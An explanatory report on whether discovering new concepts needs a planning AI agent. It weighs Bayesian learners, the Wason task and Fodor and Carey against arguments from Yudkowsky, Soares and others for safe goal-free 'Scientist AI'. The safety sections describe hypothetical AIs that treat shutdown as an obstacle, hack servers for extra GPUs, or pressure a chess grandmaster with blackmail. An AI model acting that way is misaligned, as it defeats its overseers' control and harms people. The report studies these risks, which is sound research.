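# Does discovering new concepts require an agent that plans?

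## What counts as a new concept, and what counts as a planning agent?

A concept is a reusable unit of thought, such as "mass" or "prime number", that a reasoner can apply to new cases and combine with other concepts. People acquire new concepts whenever they learn a subject, and occasionally someone forms one that nobody had before. Some researchers hold that discovering such a concept requires an agent that plans, meaning one that chooses what to investigate, sets itself subgoals and manages its own thinking. Others hold that a system could discover one by predicting, by ruling out hypotheses that fail, or by trying variants and keeping the ones that work.

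The dispute matters for artificial intelligence because planning is what worries safety researchers. A system that pursues almost any goal has some reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources, since both help with most goals. For that reason, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes "Scientist AI", a design whose core explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. If inventing concepts requires a planner, such a core cannot do the inventive part of science, and a powerful goal-free AI scientist is impossible. But "new concept", "planner" and "requires" are loose enough that two people could agree on every fact and still give opposite answers.

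### Three grades of newness

A concept is "new" here if the reasoner did not have it in usable form before. In the mildest case, it combines existing terms in a new way. An example is "twin primes", meaning pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Anyone who knows what a prime is can write the definition in a line and could easily do without the name.

A step up from this is a new term that makes descriptions or proofs much shorter. "Prime number" is such a term for somebody who has only whole numbers and multiplication. It abbreviates "a whole number above 1 that is not the product of two smaller whole numbers". Strictly speaking, the word adds nothing, because every theorem about primes still holds if its definition replaces it everywhere. But definitions build on one another. If a chain of ten definitions starts from one basic term and each uses the term before it twice,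 writing out the last one in the original vocabulary takes 2^10, or 1,024, copies of the basic term. With thirty definitions, it takes about a billion. The right terms may therefore fit on one page a proof that would otherwise be too long for anyone to find or read.

The highest grade is a new basic notion that the old vocabulary could not state in practice. For example, a child who knows numbers only from counting has no number between 1 and 2, and no description in terms of counting would identify one half for them. The definition says "in practice" because fractions can be built from whole numbers, by treating them as pairs (a, b) and counting (a, b) and (c, d) as the same fraction whenever a × d = b × c. This construction helps someone who already knows what fractions are for, but the child has no way to pick it out from the endless other rules about pairs. The border between a very useful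 abbreviation and a new basic notion therefore depends on how hard it is to construct the notion from the old vocabulary, and some cases will be borderline.

Learning fractions also changes concepts the child already had. "The next number" stops making sense, and multiplying no longer always makes things bigger. A 2023 essay, *endo dia para and ecto systemic novelty*, uses "diasystemic" for newness made up of many such shifts across a mind's existing ideas, and "endosystemic" for newness that fits beside them. Counting new words would miss most diasystemic novelty.

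Many people in this debate instead use the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's terms. *Creativity in a Nutshell* describes combinational creativity as making unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas inside an established style of thinking, or "conceptual space", such as the sonnet or a branch of chemistry. Transformational creativity changes the space, making previously inconceivable thoughts possible. Combinational and transformational creativity line up well with the two ends of the grades above, since "twin primes" is combinational and the child's first fraction is transformational. Exploratory creativity fits the middle badly. Coining "prime number" is exploratory in Boden's terms because it stays inside arithmetic, yet it changes how far a mathematician can get from there.

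Researchers disagree about whether machines are capable of all three forms of creativity. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, held that AI can model all three. Franceschelli and Musolesi, in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, argue that agents that run on language models combine and explore but do not transform, because they sample from a probabilistic model of existing human language. They also call testing for transformational creativity an open and perhaps unsolvable problem, so their conclusion rests on how the models work rather than on a test.

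Boden also distinguishes between what is new to the person and what is new to history. If a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve, the idea is new to her, though Shakespeare had it first. Newness to the person is what matters when asking what discovery requires, since the girl had to come up with the thought just as Shakespeare did. This is harder to establish for language models, because their training data includes *Macbeth* and much of the rest of the written record, so an apparent invention may be recall. A concept new to history is stronger evidence, though the question doesn't strictly require one.

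### Five kinds of discoverer

A small experiment with number triples can tell the candidates apart. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the triple 2-4-6 fit a rule. He asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples, and told them whether each one fit. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Most students first announced a narrower rule, most often "increasing in steps of two", and only six were right the first time.

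Start with a *passive eliminator*. It has a fixed list of hypotheses, and it reweights or discards them as data arrive that it did not choose. The ideal way to do this is Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here P(h) is the prior, the probability of hypothesis h before the new data d. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if h is true. P(d) is the sum of likelihood times prior over every hypothesis on the list. Suppose the list has three rules and, after seeing 2-4-6, the learner assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "consecutive even numbers", 0.3 to "steps of two" and 0.2 to "increasing". Someone else then picks triples and announces whether each one fits the true rule. The likelihood of the announcement "fits" is 1 under any rule the triple satisfies and 0 under any other.

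| News | Consecutive even numbers | Steps of two | Increasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 8-10-12 fits | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1-3-5 fits | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3-6-9 fits | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The triple 8-10-12 satisfies all three rules, so their probabilities don't change. Next, 1-3-5 rules out the even-numbers rule, and dividing the remaining probabilities, 0.3 and 0.2, by their sum gives 0.6 and 0.4. Then 3-6-9 rules out the steps-of-two rule, which leaves the learner certain of the correct rule.

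If "increasing in equal steps" replaces "increasing" on the list, with the same prior of 0.2, every number in the table stays the same, because all three triples go up in equal steps. The learner is just as certain as before, but wrong. Suppose the learner then finds out that 1-4-9 fits. That result has a probability of zero under every rule on the list, so P(d) is zero and the formula gives 0/0.

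The usual fix is to allow for errors, say a 1% chance that any announcement is false. After the first three triples, the learner then assigns "equal steps" a probability of 98.5%. But the announcement about 1-4-9 had a 1% chance under each of the three rules, so it doesn't change that probability, and neither would any number of similar surprises. A program could detect that its data are becoming very improbable and raise an alarm, but the alarm would not contain the missing rule. Bengio and colleagues accept the general point for their own design, noting that even the ideal Bayesian answer can be mistaken if the model is misspecified.

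Making the list longer adds only concepts that its makers thought of. A teaching page from the Gureckis Lab lists a full hypothesis space for a similar game with the numbers 1 to 100: 34 mathematical rules and 5,050 intervals. The rules include "primes" because the people who wrote the list knew about primes, so a learner that settles on "primes" has selected a concept that someone else supplied.

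The page also shows that passive learners can learn more from data than whether each example fits a rule. If the examples are random draws from the true rule, the likelihood of n examples under a rule that fits them all is (1/size)^n, where size is the number of cases the rule covers. With whole numbers up to 20, eight triples are consecutive evens and 1,140 are increasing, so a single random draw of 8-10-12 favours the narrow rule by more than 140 to 1. The learner gets this result without influencing which data arrive, which is the distinctive merit of a passive eliminator.

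A *one-step query chooser* picks the question with the highest immediate information value, without considering later questions. For an error-free yes-or-no question, that value in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the learner's probability of a yes. From the starting row of the table, 8-10-12 is worth 0 bits, 3-6-9 is worth 0.72 and 1-3-5 is worth 1. The chooser therefore asks about 1-3-5 first, while a passive learner might first see any number of triples like 8-10-12.

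*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) explains when the choice of test determines whether a wrong guess can be refuted. If you guess that the rule for a set of number triples is "steps of two" and the true rule is "increasing", triples that go up in twos can never refute your guess, because they all fit the true rule as well. Only a triple outside your guess, such as 2-4-7, can refute it. If your guess is too broad, only triples inside it can refute it.

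Language models show the same pattern as Wason's students. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) rebuilt the task with word categories, so that a player might see three vertebrates when the rule is "animal". Success among twelve models ranged from 12% to 75%, and models that more often tested examples fitting their own guess tended to do worse (a rank correlation of −0.78). In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) used number triples and added prompts that push a model to consider opposites or a rival rule. With these prompts, average success among the six models that reason at length before answering rose from 42% to 56%.

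Choosing questions does not add missing rules to the list, though. If "equal steps" replaces "increasing", all three rules exclude 1-4-9. Asking about 1-4-9 is then worth 0 bits, because the chooser is already sure of the answer, so it never asks the one question that would show a rule is missing. Testing and guessing may be separate skills. In data from Jhaveri and colleagues, switching on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised its success from 33% to 41%, while its ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Something other than better tests caused the improvement, quite possibly better guesses.

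A *trial-and-selection searcher* can add to the list. It produces variants, scores them with a fixed test and keeps the best. If it starts with the formula "a, a + 2, a + 4" and the triples seen so far, and makes random edits, it will sooner or later loosen the 2 to any constant. Once 1-4-9 is in the data, the variant "a < b < c" outscores its parents. Nobody has to write that rule down beforehand, as long as the notation can express it. But if all the triples fit the rule, "any three numbers" scores just as well, until somebody supplies a failure such as 6-4-2. Boden describes a similar difficulty with evolutionary art programs, which change their own rules at random and breed from the best results. Changing the rules is relatively easy, but it is hard to define what is good clearly enough for the program to evaluate the results. Such a search also tends to drop variants that don't improve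 the score immediately, even if they are halfway to an excellent one.

An *internal planner* takes steps that are thoughts and computations, and it takes them because it expects them to help later. In Wason's task, it might first list the features a number rule could involve (order, spacing, evenness) and decide to find out first whether order matters. Making the list eliminates no hypothesis and earns no score. One of Wason's successful students tried increasing even numbers with various gaps, then 6-4-2, then uneven gaps, then odd numbers. This looks like a plan of this kind, but the student could equally have chosen each test as it came. We often cannot tell from a record of behaviour which kind of discoverer produced it.

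An *external planner* also takes steps that change the world outside it. It might ask Wason for more time or secretly read his notes. In science, it might build a telescope. It can get data that nobody was going to supply, and its subgoals can extend to money, computing power and other people. Most of the safety worry is about these subgoals.

"Planning agent" here means an internal or external planner. A one-step query chooser acts but does not plan, and neither does trial and selection, even when its products look designed. Real systems combine these kinds. Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish agents, in which a language model directs its own steps, from workflows, in which a developer has fixed the steps in advance and so has done much of the planning. Bengio and colleagues would put any agency that creative thought needs into separate code around the predictor, where people can audit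 it. Anyone who says that a system discovered something without planning therefore has to say what they count as part of the system, because a person who picked the problem and wrote the scoring test was also a planner.

### Three readings of "requires"

On the strictest reading, "discovery requires a planner" means that discovery without a planner is logically impossible. A single counterexample refutes that. For any concept that can be expressed in a given notation, one counterexample is a procedure that goes through all expressions in order of length and tests each. It involves no planning and eventually reaches "a < b < c". This counterexample is less clear-cut for a new basic notion, because someone has to supply a notation that can express it, though a general programming language would probably do.

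Testing every possible expression becomes impractical as expressions get longer. With 20 symbols there are 20^10 expressions of length ten, or about ten trillion, and a machine testing a billion a second would finish in under three hours. At length thirty there are about 10^39, and the same machine would need some 3 × 10^22 years. So a more serious reading of the claim is that no method without planning can discover new concepts with resources that anybody will ever have. To refute this, a counterexample has to include an account of the resources the method needs, and those resources have to stay attainable as the concepts get harder.

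The weakest reading is that discovery without a planner is only slower in practice, perhaps by a factor of ten. A goal-free scientist is then possible, but it would be hard to persuade people to wait for it while their competitors use planners.

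## Why do some researchers say that new insight needs a planner?

Researchers who think insight needs a planner mostly accept that other routes are logically possible. In September 2021, the AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could understand the world better than people do while being much less of an agent. Yudkowsky said that much of his concern was about what happens first, with techniques resembling modern machine learning, rather than what can be done in principle. His claim is about systems that people could actually build, so a program that needs 10^22 years to finish doesn't refute it.

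### The nanobot argument

The case is easiest to follow with a concrete task. Suppose someone asks an AI to design a nanobot, a working machine on the scale of molecules. Nobody knows how to build one, so the AI can't look the design up. The argument for a planner then goes like this:

1. The design is hard enough to need new insights.
2. To find them, the AI has to choose what to read and think about. It might go back to a particular paper, or think through one possibility and leave another alone.
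3. Choosing well requires subgoals. The AI may have to take a detour into boron chemistry, which has no value in itself, because a later step depends on it.
4. Finding good subgoals plausibly requires metacognition, such as noticing that it is stuck and working out why.
5. Anything that does all this is making and carrying out plans for how to produce the design. It is an agent, or close to one, and it is trying to design a nanobot.

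A system can choose what to think about without planning, for example by picking queries one step at a time. The argument for a planner therefore depends on the claim about subgoals. Subgoals can greatly reduce the number of sequences a search has to try. Suppose the design is ten thoughts away, with 20 sensible next thoughts at each point. A blind search has 20^10 sequences to try, or about ten trillion. If the designer can recognise a useful halfway point, such as understanding how boron forms bonds, it needs at most 20^5 sequences to get there and another 20^5 to finish, or 6.4 million in total.

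But that saving comes from recognising the halfway point, which searchers that don't plan can also do. If a developer wrote a score that went up at the halfway point, a trial-and-selection searcher would save just as much. A searcher needs its own subgoals only when nobody can say in advance what the halfway points are. That is presumably common when the insight is really new, but how common is an empirical question.

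So far, all the planning is internal. If the AI only read and thought, proponents of this argument would have much less to fear while it worked, though they would still have to worry that the finished design was secretly built to cause harm. But "read this paper to understand boron better" and "seize more computers to understand boron better" serve the same subgoal, and the second plan, which is external, may work better. As far as the proponents know, nobody can build a powerful agent that would reliably stick to internal plans.

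### Thinking as a series of choices

One model of the human brain explains how thinking could literally be a way of taking actions. In this model, the cortex generates a thought, within limits set by the senses and existing knowledge. Someone looking at an empty desk can't think "I am looking at a cat on my desk", though they can imagine one. Many thoughts remain possible, and other circuits predict what each will lead to, such as a sweet taste or tears. Circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which are mostly innate, then turn those predictions into an overall rating. A thought with a good rating stays and leads to further thoughts, while one with a bad rating is replaced. Through reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, the person gradually gets better at producing thoughts that get good ratings.

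Neuroscientists have not reached a consensus on this proposal, but parts of it fit ordinary experience. Someone who thinks "I'll go to the gym" and then "what about the café?" is comparing two thoughts in sequence. Recordings from the hippocampus suggest that rats at a fork in a maze also imagine the two routes one after the other.

If the model is right, a chemist who decides to think about boron is acting in much the same sense as one who reaches for a flask. This helps explain why a system good at choosing thoughts might become good at choosing physical actions. The model is weaker evidence that every discoverer has to work this way. It traces the ability to choose thoughts back to something like the way bacteria swim, which is to keep going while conditions improve and turn in random directions more often when conditions get worse. A bacterium reaches better conditions this way without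 planning. Planning requires judging a thought partly by where later thoughts will lead, and the model does not show that discovery depends on this.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes a broader claim, covering machines as well as brains. It argues that AIs confined to pure computation will be less intelligent and less efficient than ones that learn to choose their own actions, because all problems are reinforcement-learning problems. If that is correct, agents would outcompete a goal-free discoverer, but the goal-free discoverer might still find new concepts.

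### Long tasks and "wanting"

Nate Soares, who moderated the 2021 debate, bases his argument on what long tasks require. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he says that an AI "wants" an outcome in the behaviourist sense, whatever its inner states, if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

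Long projects in a complicated world keep running into surprises. A system that turns to something else at each surprise won't finish, so Soares considers the link between finishing such projects and wanting an outcome almost tautological. He adds that the system need not want what its developers trained it to want. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, yet humans invented birth control. Such a system treats a person who tries to shut it down as another obstacle.

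Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied under Soares's post that this argument conflates two kinds of wanting. A system may be very good at answering "which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" and just as good at answering it for Y. If "wanting X" means only that the system suggests ways around obstacles when asked for X, the user can change what it wants by changing the request. Arguments about danger depend on the system having wants that the user can't control or test. Another reply described an AI trained for six-month projects by a person who rates each hour of work on how promising it looks. That AI might learn to take steps that raters approve of without pursuing the six-month result, though it might also perform worse.

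Christiano's distinction seems right, and it narrows what Soares has shown. A long investigation probably needs something that keeps returning to the problem after failures, but that could be a person who keeps asking or a program that restates the question every hour.

### Does the argument work for chess?

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raemon's paraphrase of a real conversation with John Wentworth, focuses on the search for a plan rather than on the AI. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He argues that even before any agent chooses from the list, most of the plans that might work involve goal-directed reasoning and acquiring resources, since those help with nearly everything. Most ways of acquiring resources also conflict with human values, which take a lot of information to specify. So an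 "oracle" that only writes plans would still have this problem.

Ngo replied by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks throughout the argument. With "win a chess game against a grandmaster", the argument clearly fails, because programs that can do this exist and have done no harm. He thought it very likely failed for writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, and guessed that it failed for proving the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when he wrote and was proved with AI in November 2026. He was willing to concede that it works for taking over the galaxy. Since the argument has the same structure every time, something specific to curing cancer has to explain why it belongs with taking over the galaxy and not with chess. The fact that people need a lot of agency to cure cancer isn't enough, because people are poorly optimised for abstract thinking, which is why computers beat them at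 chess so easily. As Ngo points out in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, AI solved several "grand challenges" with systems far less general than people had expected to need.

The test is a better objection to the claim that planning is dangerous than to the claim that insight requires it. One commenter noted that chess programs search through actions and evaluate the consequences. A program that gives up a bishop because of where that leads six moves later is planning, though only on an imaginary board. So chess shows that planners can be narrow and harmless, but not that systems can solve hard problems without planning.

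Other replies tried to explain what separates the cases. One suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Ngo asked why the line should fall at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level, and nobody gave a number. Another suggested that a chess program can only make chess moves, so its developers can state the goal completely. A general system asked to help someone win has other options. One commenter imagined it advising the player to ask the grandmaster about a trip to Madrid, so that the grandmaster would realise the player knew about his affair and lose on purpose.

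Ngo agreed that a very powerful agent might do that sort of thing, but said such an agent would be dangerous whatever task it was given. He was asking about the first AI able to do the task at all. He argued that humans took over the world without first solving the Riemann hypothesis because evolution shaped them more for getting things done than for mathematics. An AI could be shaped more for mathematics than for getting things done.

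In the debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky partly exempted mathematics. He said human mathematicians have plenty of goals, since they prove subtheorems on the way to theorems. But he thought a fixed outer program might direct a machine's search instead, as in AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself. With enough memorised patterns and enough search, such a machine might prove something like the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. He wasn't sure this would work, but his model of intelligence didn't rule it out. The exemption is limited because the machine he described never abstracts mathematics as deeply as people do, so its proof might contain no new concept. Ngo said he had in mind a system that understood mathematics more deeply than people.

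Yudkowsky thought science was harder to exempt. A scientist forms hypotheses about the real world and usually also has to design experiments. Yudkowsky counted designing experiments as planning because it means searching for a set-up whose consequences distinguish the hypotheses. In this report's terms, that is often only a one-step query choice. Planning begins when an experiment is worth doing for the sake of a later one, or when someone has to build the equipment first. Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing about an AI that only analyses observations it had no influence over, such as results from a particle collider. Yudkowsky called this more dangerous than mathematics but maybe less dangerous than active science.

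Each also suspected the other of a systematic error. Yudkowsky said that people who don't know what theorem-proving and manipulating humans have in common will overestimate how easily the two can be separated, like someone who thinks a system could drive red cars well but have no ability to drive blue ones. Ngo answered that people who don't know how abilities work also tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that this happens, and said that somebody who had never heard of eyes and ears might assume that any mind that sees must also hear. He said he hadn't had much luck explaining the shared machinery to anyone, so this part of his case rests on intuition.

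### Writing the plan down in advance

Soares argues, also under *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, that an oracle couldn't avoid being an agent by giving people a list of steps, because a list can't cope with unpredictable results. Suppose a project involves twelve experiments in a row, each with five possible results. A complete plan has to cover 5^12 sequences of results, or about 244 million, while a scientist on the spot deals only with the twelve results that occur. The right response to a surprising result is often to reorganise one's concepts, so whoever writes the list would have to invent suitable concepts for every way the experiments might go.

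So Soares expects an oracle to do one of four things: find no plan, run out of memory and time, give a plan that includes running a reasoner, or request each new observation and recommend one action at a time. The first two are useless. The other two still rely on a reasoner, which people have to make safe. He allows that curing cancer might be an exception, since a huge amount of fast trial and error could be enough.

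The discussion then turned to whether a perfect chess book could make a beginner strong. Rules such as "capture towards the centre" cover a huge number of positions without including a reasoner that can play chess. One commenter imagined a book that taught a hundred new concepts as useful as "pressure" or "development". Another doubted that this would be enough against Magnus Carlsen, who would still calculate further and blunder less. Soares accepted that plans can be compressed somewhat without containing a full reasoner. New concepts are a good way to compress them, but somebody has to discover those concepts before they can go in the book.

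Soares's argument shows that whoever forms concepts from surprising results has to be there when the results come in, but not that they have to plan. A passive eliminator also responds to each result as it arrives, without writing out every possible future first. It can't add a missing hypothesis to its list, though, and the two sides disagree about whether adding one takes planning.

### From reading papers to taking computers

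Even if new insight requires a planner, that planner might plan only within its research. Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott discussed this in *Context-dependent consequentialism*, a 2024 dialogue that they published unfinished. They agreed that an AI able to carry out a six-month machine-learning project by human methods has to set objectives, divide them into smaller ones and revise its plans. MacDermott thought it could do this while ignoring some routes to success. For example, it might be able to hack a server to get more GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, but see no reason to. He distinguished how much a system knows from how much of that knowledge it uses for planning. For example, a system might choose chess moves by looking ahead but choose jokes by repeating ones it had heard.

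Gillen replied that research constantly requires noticing a gap in one's knowledge, filling it and using the result in further planning. He argued that an AI that has practised this in thousands of situations has learned a general skill, and that a shortage of GPUs is just another gap. He claimed that any really novel six-month project contains more than ten parts that are further from the training data than getting the GPUs would be. MacDermott had no refutation ready. But the argument depends on the word "further", which Gillen admitted was not well defined. Two tasks that look equally unfamiliar to a person may not be equally unfamiliar to a trained network. Being able to take the GPUs is also different from being inclined to, and training that penalises the behaviour could affect the inclination without affecting the ability.

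### Does new understanding bring a mind with it?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has written a series of essays about how minds take in new ideas, reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. In *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* (2023) he writes that agency "comes along with novelty" and does so without warning. Part of his reasoning is that understanding is provisional. A child who first learns fractions as slices of cake will later need them for speeds and probabilities, and the cake example doesn't show how to apply them there. Something has to notice the new case, investigate it and rework the idea. Likewise, a 3D simulation of a coffee cup needs further work before it helps anyone pick up a cup, classify it or talk about it, so the simulation is not yet a concept of a coffee cup.

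That is a good argument that a concept needs a mind to use it, but an existing mind is enough. When a person has an idea and absorbs it, they use their own agency, which is much the same before and after. A program could give a mathematician a definition to extend. This arrangement stops working if the program supplies ideas faster than people can absorb them, because some other agency would then have to use the rest.

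Benson-Tilsen also argues from the nature of search. People often run a program to solve a problem they don't want to work through themselves. The harder the problem, the more understanding the program has to find that wasn't in the problem statement. A program that finds a thousand new ideas could contain a thousand unrelated tricks, but the simpler explanation is that it has a general way of finding ideas and will go on to find more. He thinks that something that can do this almost without limit is a mind, and that minds have agency.

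The last step is doubtful, because biological evolution has produced new designs for billions of years without planning. But it also produced a species that plans, which is the kind of outcome he is warning about. He does recognise limits on what some searches can do. A perfect chess program would explore a vast number of positions, yet an observer could predict that it would win any winnable game and have no other effects, provided that its opponent didn't try to cause any.

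Suppose an agent gains a great deal of new understanding. If it absorbs the ideas fully, the language in which it states its goals changes. For example, an agent with the goal "protect living things" has to reinterpret that goal when it learns about viruses, and its old concepts don't determine whether viruses count, so its values may drift. If it keeps the ideas separate, some other agency has to use them, and the two may conflict. Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that weighs every program that could have produced its data, shows how this second problem could arise. In principle it can find any pattern that a computer could generate, but nothing connects what it finds to the thinking of the person who ran it. The agent could instead act on new ideas only where their consequences have a clear meaning in its old terms, which would protect its values but waste much of what it had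 learned.

In *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), Benson-Tilsen says that human values, at least, are not a separate part of the mind. Liking blueberries, for example, depends on eyes that have learned to spot them and hands that have learned to pick them. On this account, valuing blueberries requires a concept of blueberries, but it doesn't follow that having the concept requires valuing them. It might still be possible to remove a discoverer's goals and keep its concepts.

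The essay also offers a partial way out of the choice between drift and conflict. Someone who wants a country to make its decisions through a parliament isn't committed to particular decisions, so they can keep that value as they learn new ideas. Benson-Tilsen calls this a process value. It lasts only if the process keeps up with new ideas, since a parliament that can't understand a powerful new technology will lose control to someone who can. He gives curiosity a special role because it directs the mind toward what it doesn't yet understand. If someone is curious about ants, their concepts of ants are open to revision, because the curiosity may lead them to investigate. So a discoverer may need a drive to learn, but this is a weaker requirement than planning, because a curious discoverer can choose what to look at next without considering what comes after.

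### The premises that evidence can test

Evidence can't settle every part of this case. Soares's link between long tasks and wanting is close to a definition, and no experiment could show that every idea stays open to extension forever. Several other premises could turn out to be false:

- **Hard discoveries need concepts that passive learning can't supply.** A learner that only predicted, or only reweighted hypotheses, would refute this by forming a new basic notion and using it on unfamiliar cases.
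- **A discoverer has to choose its own observations.** Experiments can compare learners that choose their data with learners that receive the same amount from someone else.
- **The choices have to look ahead.** This fails if one-step query choice, or selection with a fixed score, finds equally difficult concepts at a similar cost.
- **A discoverer has to direct its own thinking.** The opposing evidence would be a fixed outer program that is as good at deciding what to compute next, including on problems its developers hadn't foreseen.
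- **Successful discoverers have in fact planned.** Scientists' notebooks may show whether they took a detour for the sake of a later step or stumbled on its use afterwards. Records of AI systems that solved open problems may show whether the subgoals came from the system or from its developers.
- **Skill at internal planning spreads to external planning.** If it does, capable research systems should sometimes go after forbidden resources when these would help, even without training to do so.

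## Can ruling out hypotheses from a fixed list yield a new concept?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for more than thirty years that nobody learns a really new concept by testing hypotheses. If he was right, a passive eliminator can't discover one, however much data it gets. Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, published the transcript of a symposium at which he gave the argument in three steps:

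1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about it and checking them against experience.
2. A learner has to state its hypotheses in concepts it already has. It therefore can't learn a primitive concept, meaning one that isn't built from other concepts, because it would need that very concept to state the right hypothesis.
3. Most concepts are primitive.

It follows that people don't learn most of their concepts.

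Suppose an experimenter calls some objects "daxes", and a child works out that a dax is anything small or red. The child has learned what the word means, but already had the concepts "small", "red" and "or". If the child had no concept of red and nothing to build it from, no hypothesis on the child's list would mention red, and the data could only shift probability among the hypotheses that were on it.

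Step 3 is a factual claim. Fodor looked at attempts to define ordinary words and concluded that nearly all had failed, apart from terms such as "prime number" that people had designed to be definable. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) traces his views over three decades. For a time he held that even the concept of a carburetor was innate and needed only the right experience to trigger it, though he admitted in 1981 that he wasn't convinced himself.

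Steps 1 and 2 matter more for discovery. If they are correct, a learner can reach "twin primes" or "prime number", which it can define in terms it already has, but it can't reach a new basic notion, such as a child's first concept of a fraction. This applies to planners too. A planner can decide to find out why a stone falls faster than a feather, but deciding to look for the concept that explains this doesn't help if the only way to form that concept is to test a hypothesis that already contains it.

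### How children get to seven

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, rejects both steps. Some learning involves no hypotheses. For example, an animal that becomes ill after eating an unfamiliar food will avoid it afterwards, without comparing explanations. Carey also denies that every new concept has to be a logical combination of old ones.

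Carey's best-known example is number. *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2011) argues that babies are born with more than raw sensations to build on. They can keep track of a few individual objects at once, and they have a sense of approximate quantity that works by ratio, so 10 and 20 are easier to tell apart than 10 and 11. But neither ability lets a child think of exactly seven things.

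Young children first learn "one, two, three, four, five" as a list of words. At first they know only that "one" goes with single objects, and if asked for two or five they hand over some other number. Later they learn "two", and later still "three". Then, often at around three and a half, they suddenly grasp how the whole list works. In Carey's explanation, the child notices that moving to the next word in the list goes with adding one more object. The word "seven", until then a placeholder with a position in the list but no meaning of its own, now means exactly one more than six.

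Carey calls this process Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The word "bootstrapping" comes from the impossible feat of pulling yourself up by your own bootstraps. Carey (2004) keeps the term partly because the process is supposed to explain learning that many people have argued is impossible. She also uses it to explain how the concept of number grew in the history of mathematics to include zero, fractions and negative numbers.

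The philosopher Georges Rey objects that a child who can reach a concept by bootstrapping must have possessed it from the start, and that bootstrapping only makes the concept "manifest", or available for thinking. Carey replies that this sense of "possess" is empty, because it implies that everyone is born with every concept they will ever use, including "quark". Psychologists want to explain how a concept becomes available. Her reply also answers the objection for discovery, since a physicist who first makes "quark" available to anyone has discovered something.

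A harder problem for Carey is explaining where the parallel comes from. As Rule and Piantadosi point out, she doesn't specify which analogies a child can consider. If a child could consider only a handful, including this one, an eliminator could pick it out. If there were millions, most of the explanation would be missing.

### Dancers, zebras and magnets

In his 2008 book *LOT 2*, Fodor dropped step 3 and extended his argument to every concept. He said that being able to think of something as a C is enough to have the concept C. Testing a hypothesis about Cs requires thinking of things as Cs, so the learner has the concept before the test begins. By this argument, people can't learn even "bachelor", because they must already be able to think about unmarried men to test whether bachelors are unmarried men.

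Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, answer with the example of a dancer who has missed the class on Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance. She watches the others, forms a description of the sequence, notices mistakes and watches again. Eventually only one move is missing from her description. When she sees which move it is, she knows what the full sequence must be before she has put it together in her mind. She had evidence for the concept before she had the concept, so learning it this way isn't circular. They add that many concepts don't need testing. Someone who knows about swans and the colour black can get the concept "black swan" by seeing one.

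These concepts are easier cases because they are combinations. Margolis and Laurence use "zebra" as an example of a primitive concept. A child sees a zebra, stores its shape and stripes, and attaches them to a new mental symbol. The child also tends to assume that animals of one kind share a hidden nature, and so stops calling something a zebra after learning that it is a painted horse. Together these habits tie the symbol to zebras without the child having to test a hypothesis about what the symbol means.

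In *LOT 2*, Fodor had replied to an earlier version of this account. On his view, the child learns a theory about zebras, and having the theory causes the child to acquire the concept, but it doesn't follow that the child *learned* the concept. The theory might even be wrong, since ancient Greeks who took stars for holes in the heavens could still think about stars. In principle, a bump on the head could install a theory, and that wouldn't count as learning. Margolis and Laurence respond that Fodor set out to show that concept learning is impossible, so a few odd cases aren't enough. He would have to show that an ordinary child looking at an ordinary zebra doesn't learn the concept either.

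Fodor himself proposed that people learn a stereotype, which the brain then turns into a concept by a purely biological process. Much of the disagreement here is about which processes count as "learning". On either account, the child gains a usable new concept without a plan. But "zebra" is an easy concept to discover, because zebras have visible stripes and human minds seem well prepared to sort animals into kinds. People did not discover the concepts of mass and gene this way.

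*Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo* (Deigan, 2021) identifies a different gap in the circularity argument. Suppose Cindy draws ball 58 at random from a bag of 10,000 numbered balls. Nobody would say that she had the ability to draw that ball. Similarly, a learner that generates hypotheses at random may happen to think of one involving a new notion that it couldn't yet think of at will. If the data support the hypothesis, the learner keeps it, and only then becomes able to think of the notion at will.

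Deigan's example is Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum's computer model of how children learn about magnets. The learner starts with a theory that divides objects into magnets, which attract one another, and everything else. A random change to the theory then adds a third class for objects, such as paper clips, that magnets attract but that don't attract one another. The new theory predicts the observations better, so the learner usually adopts it.

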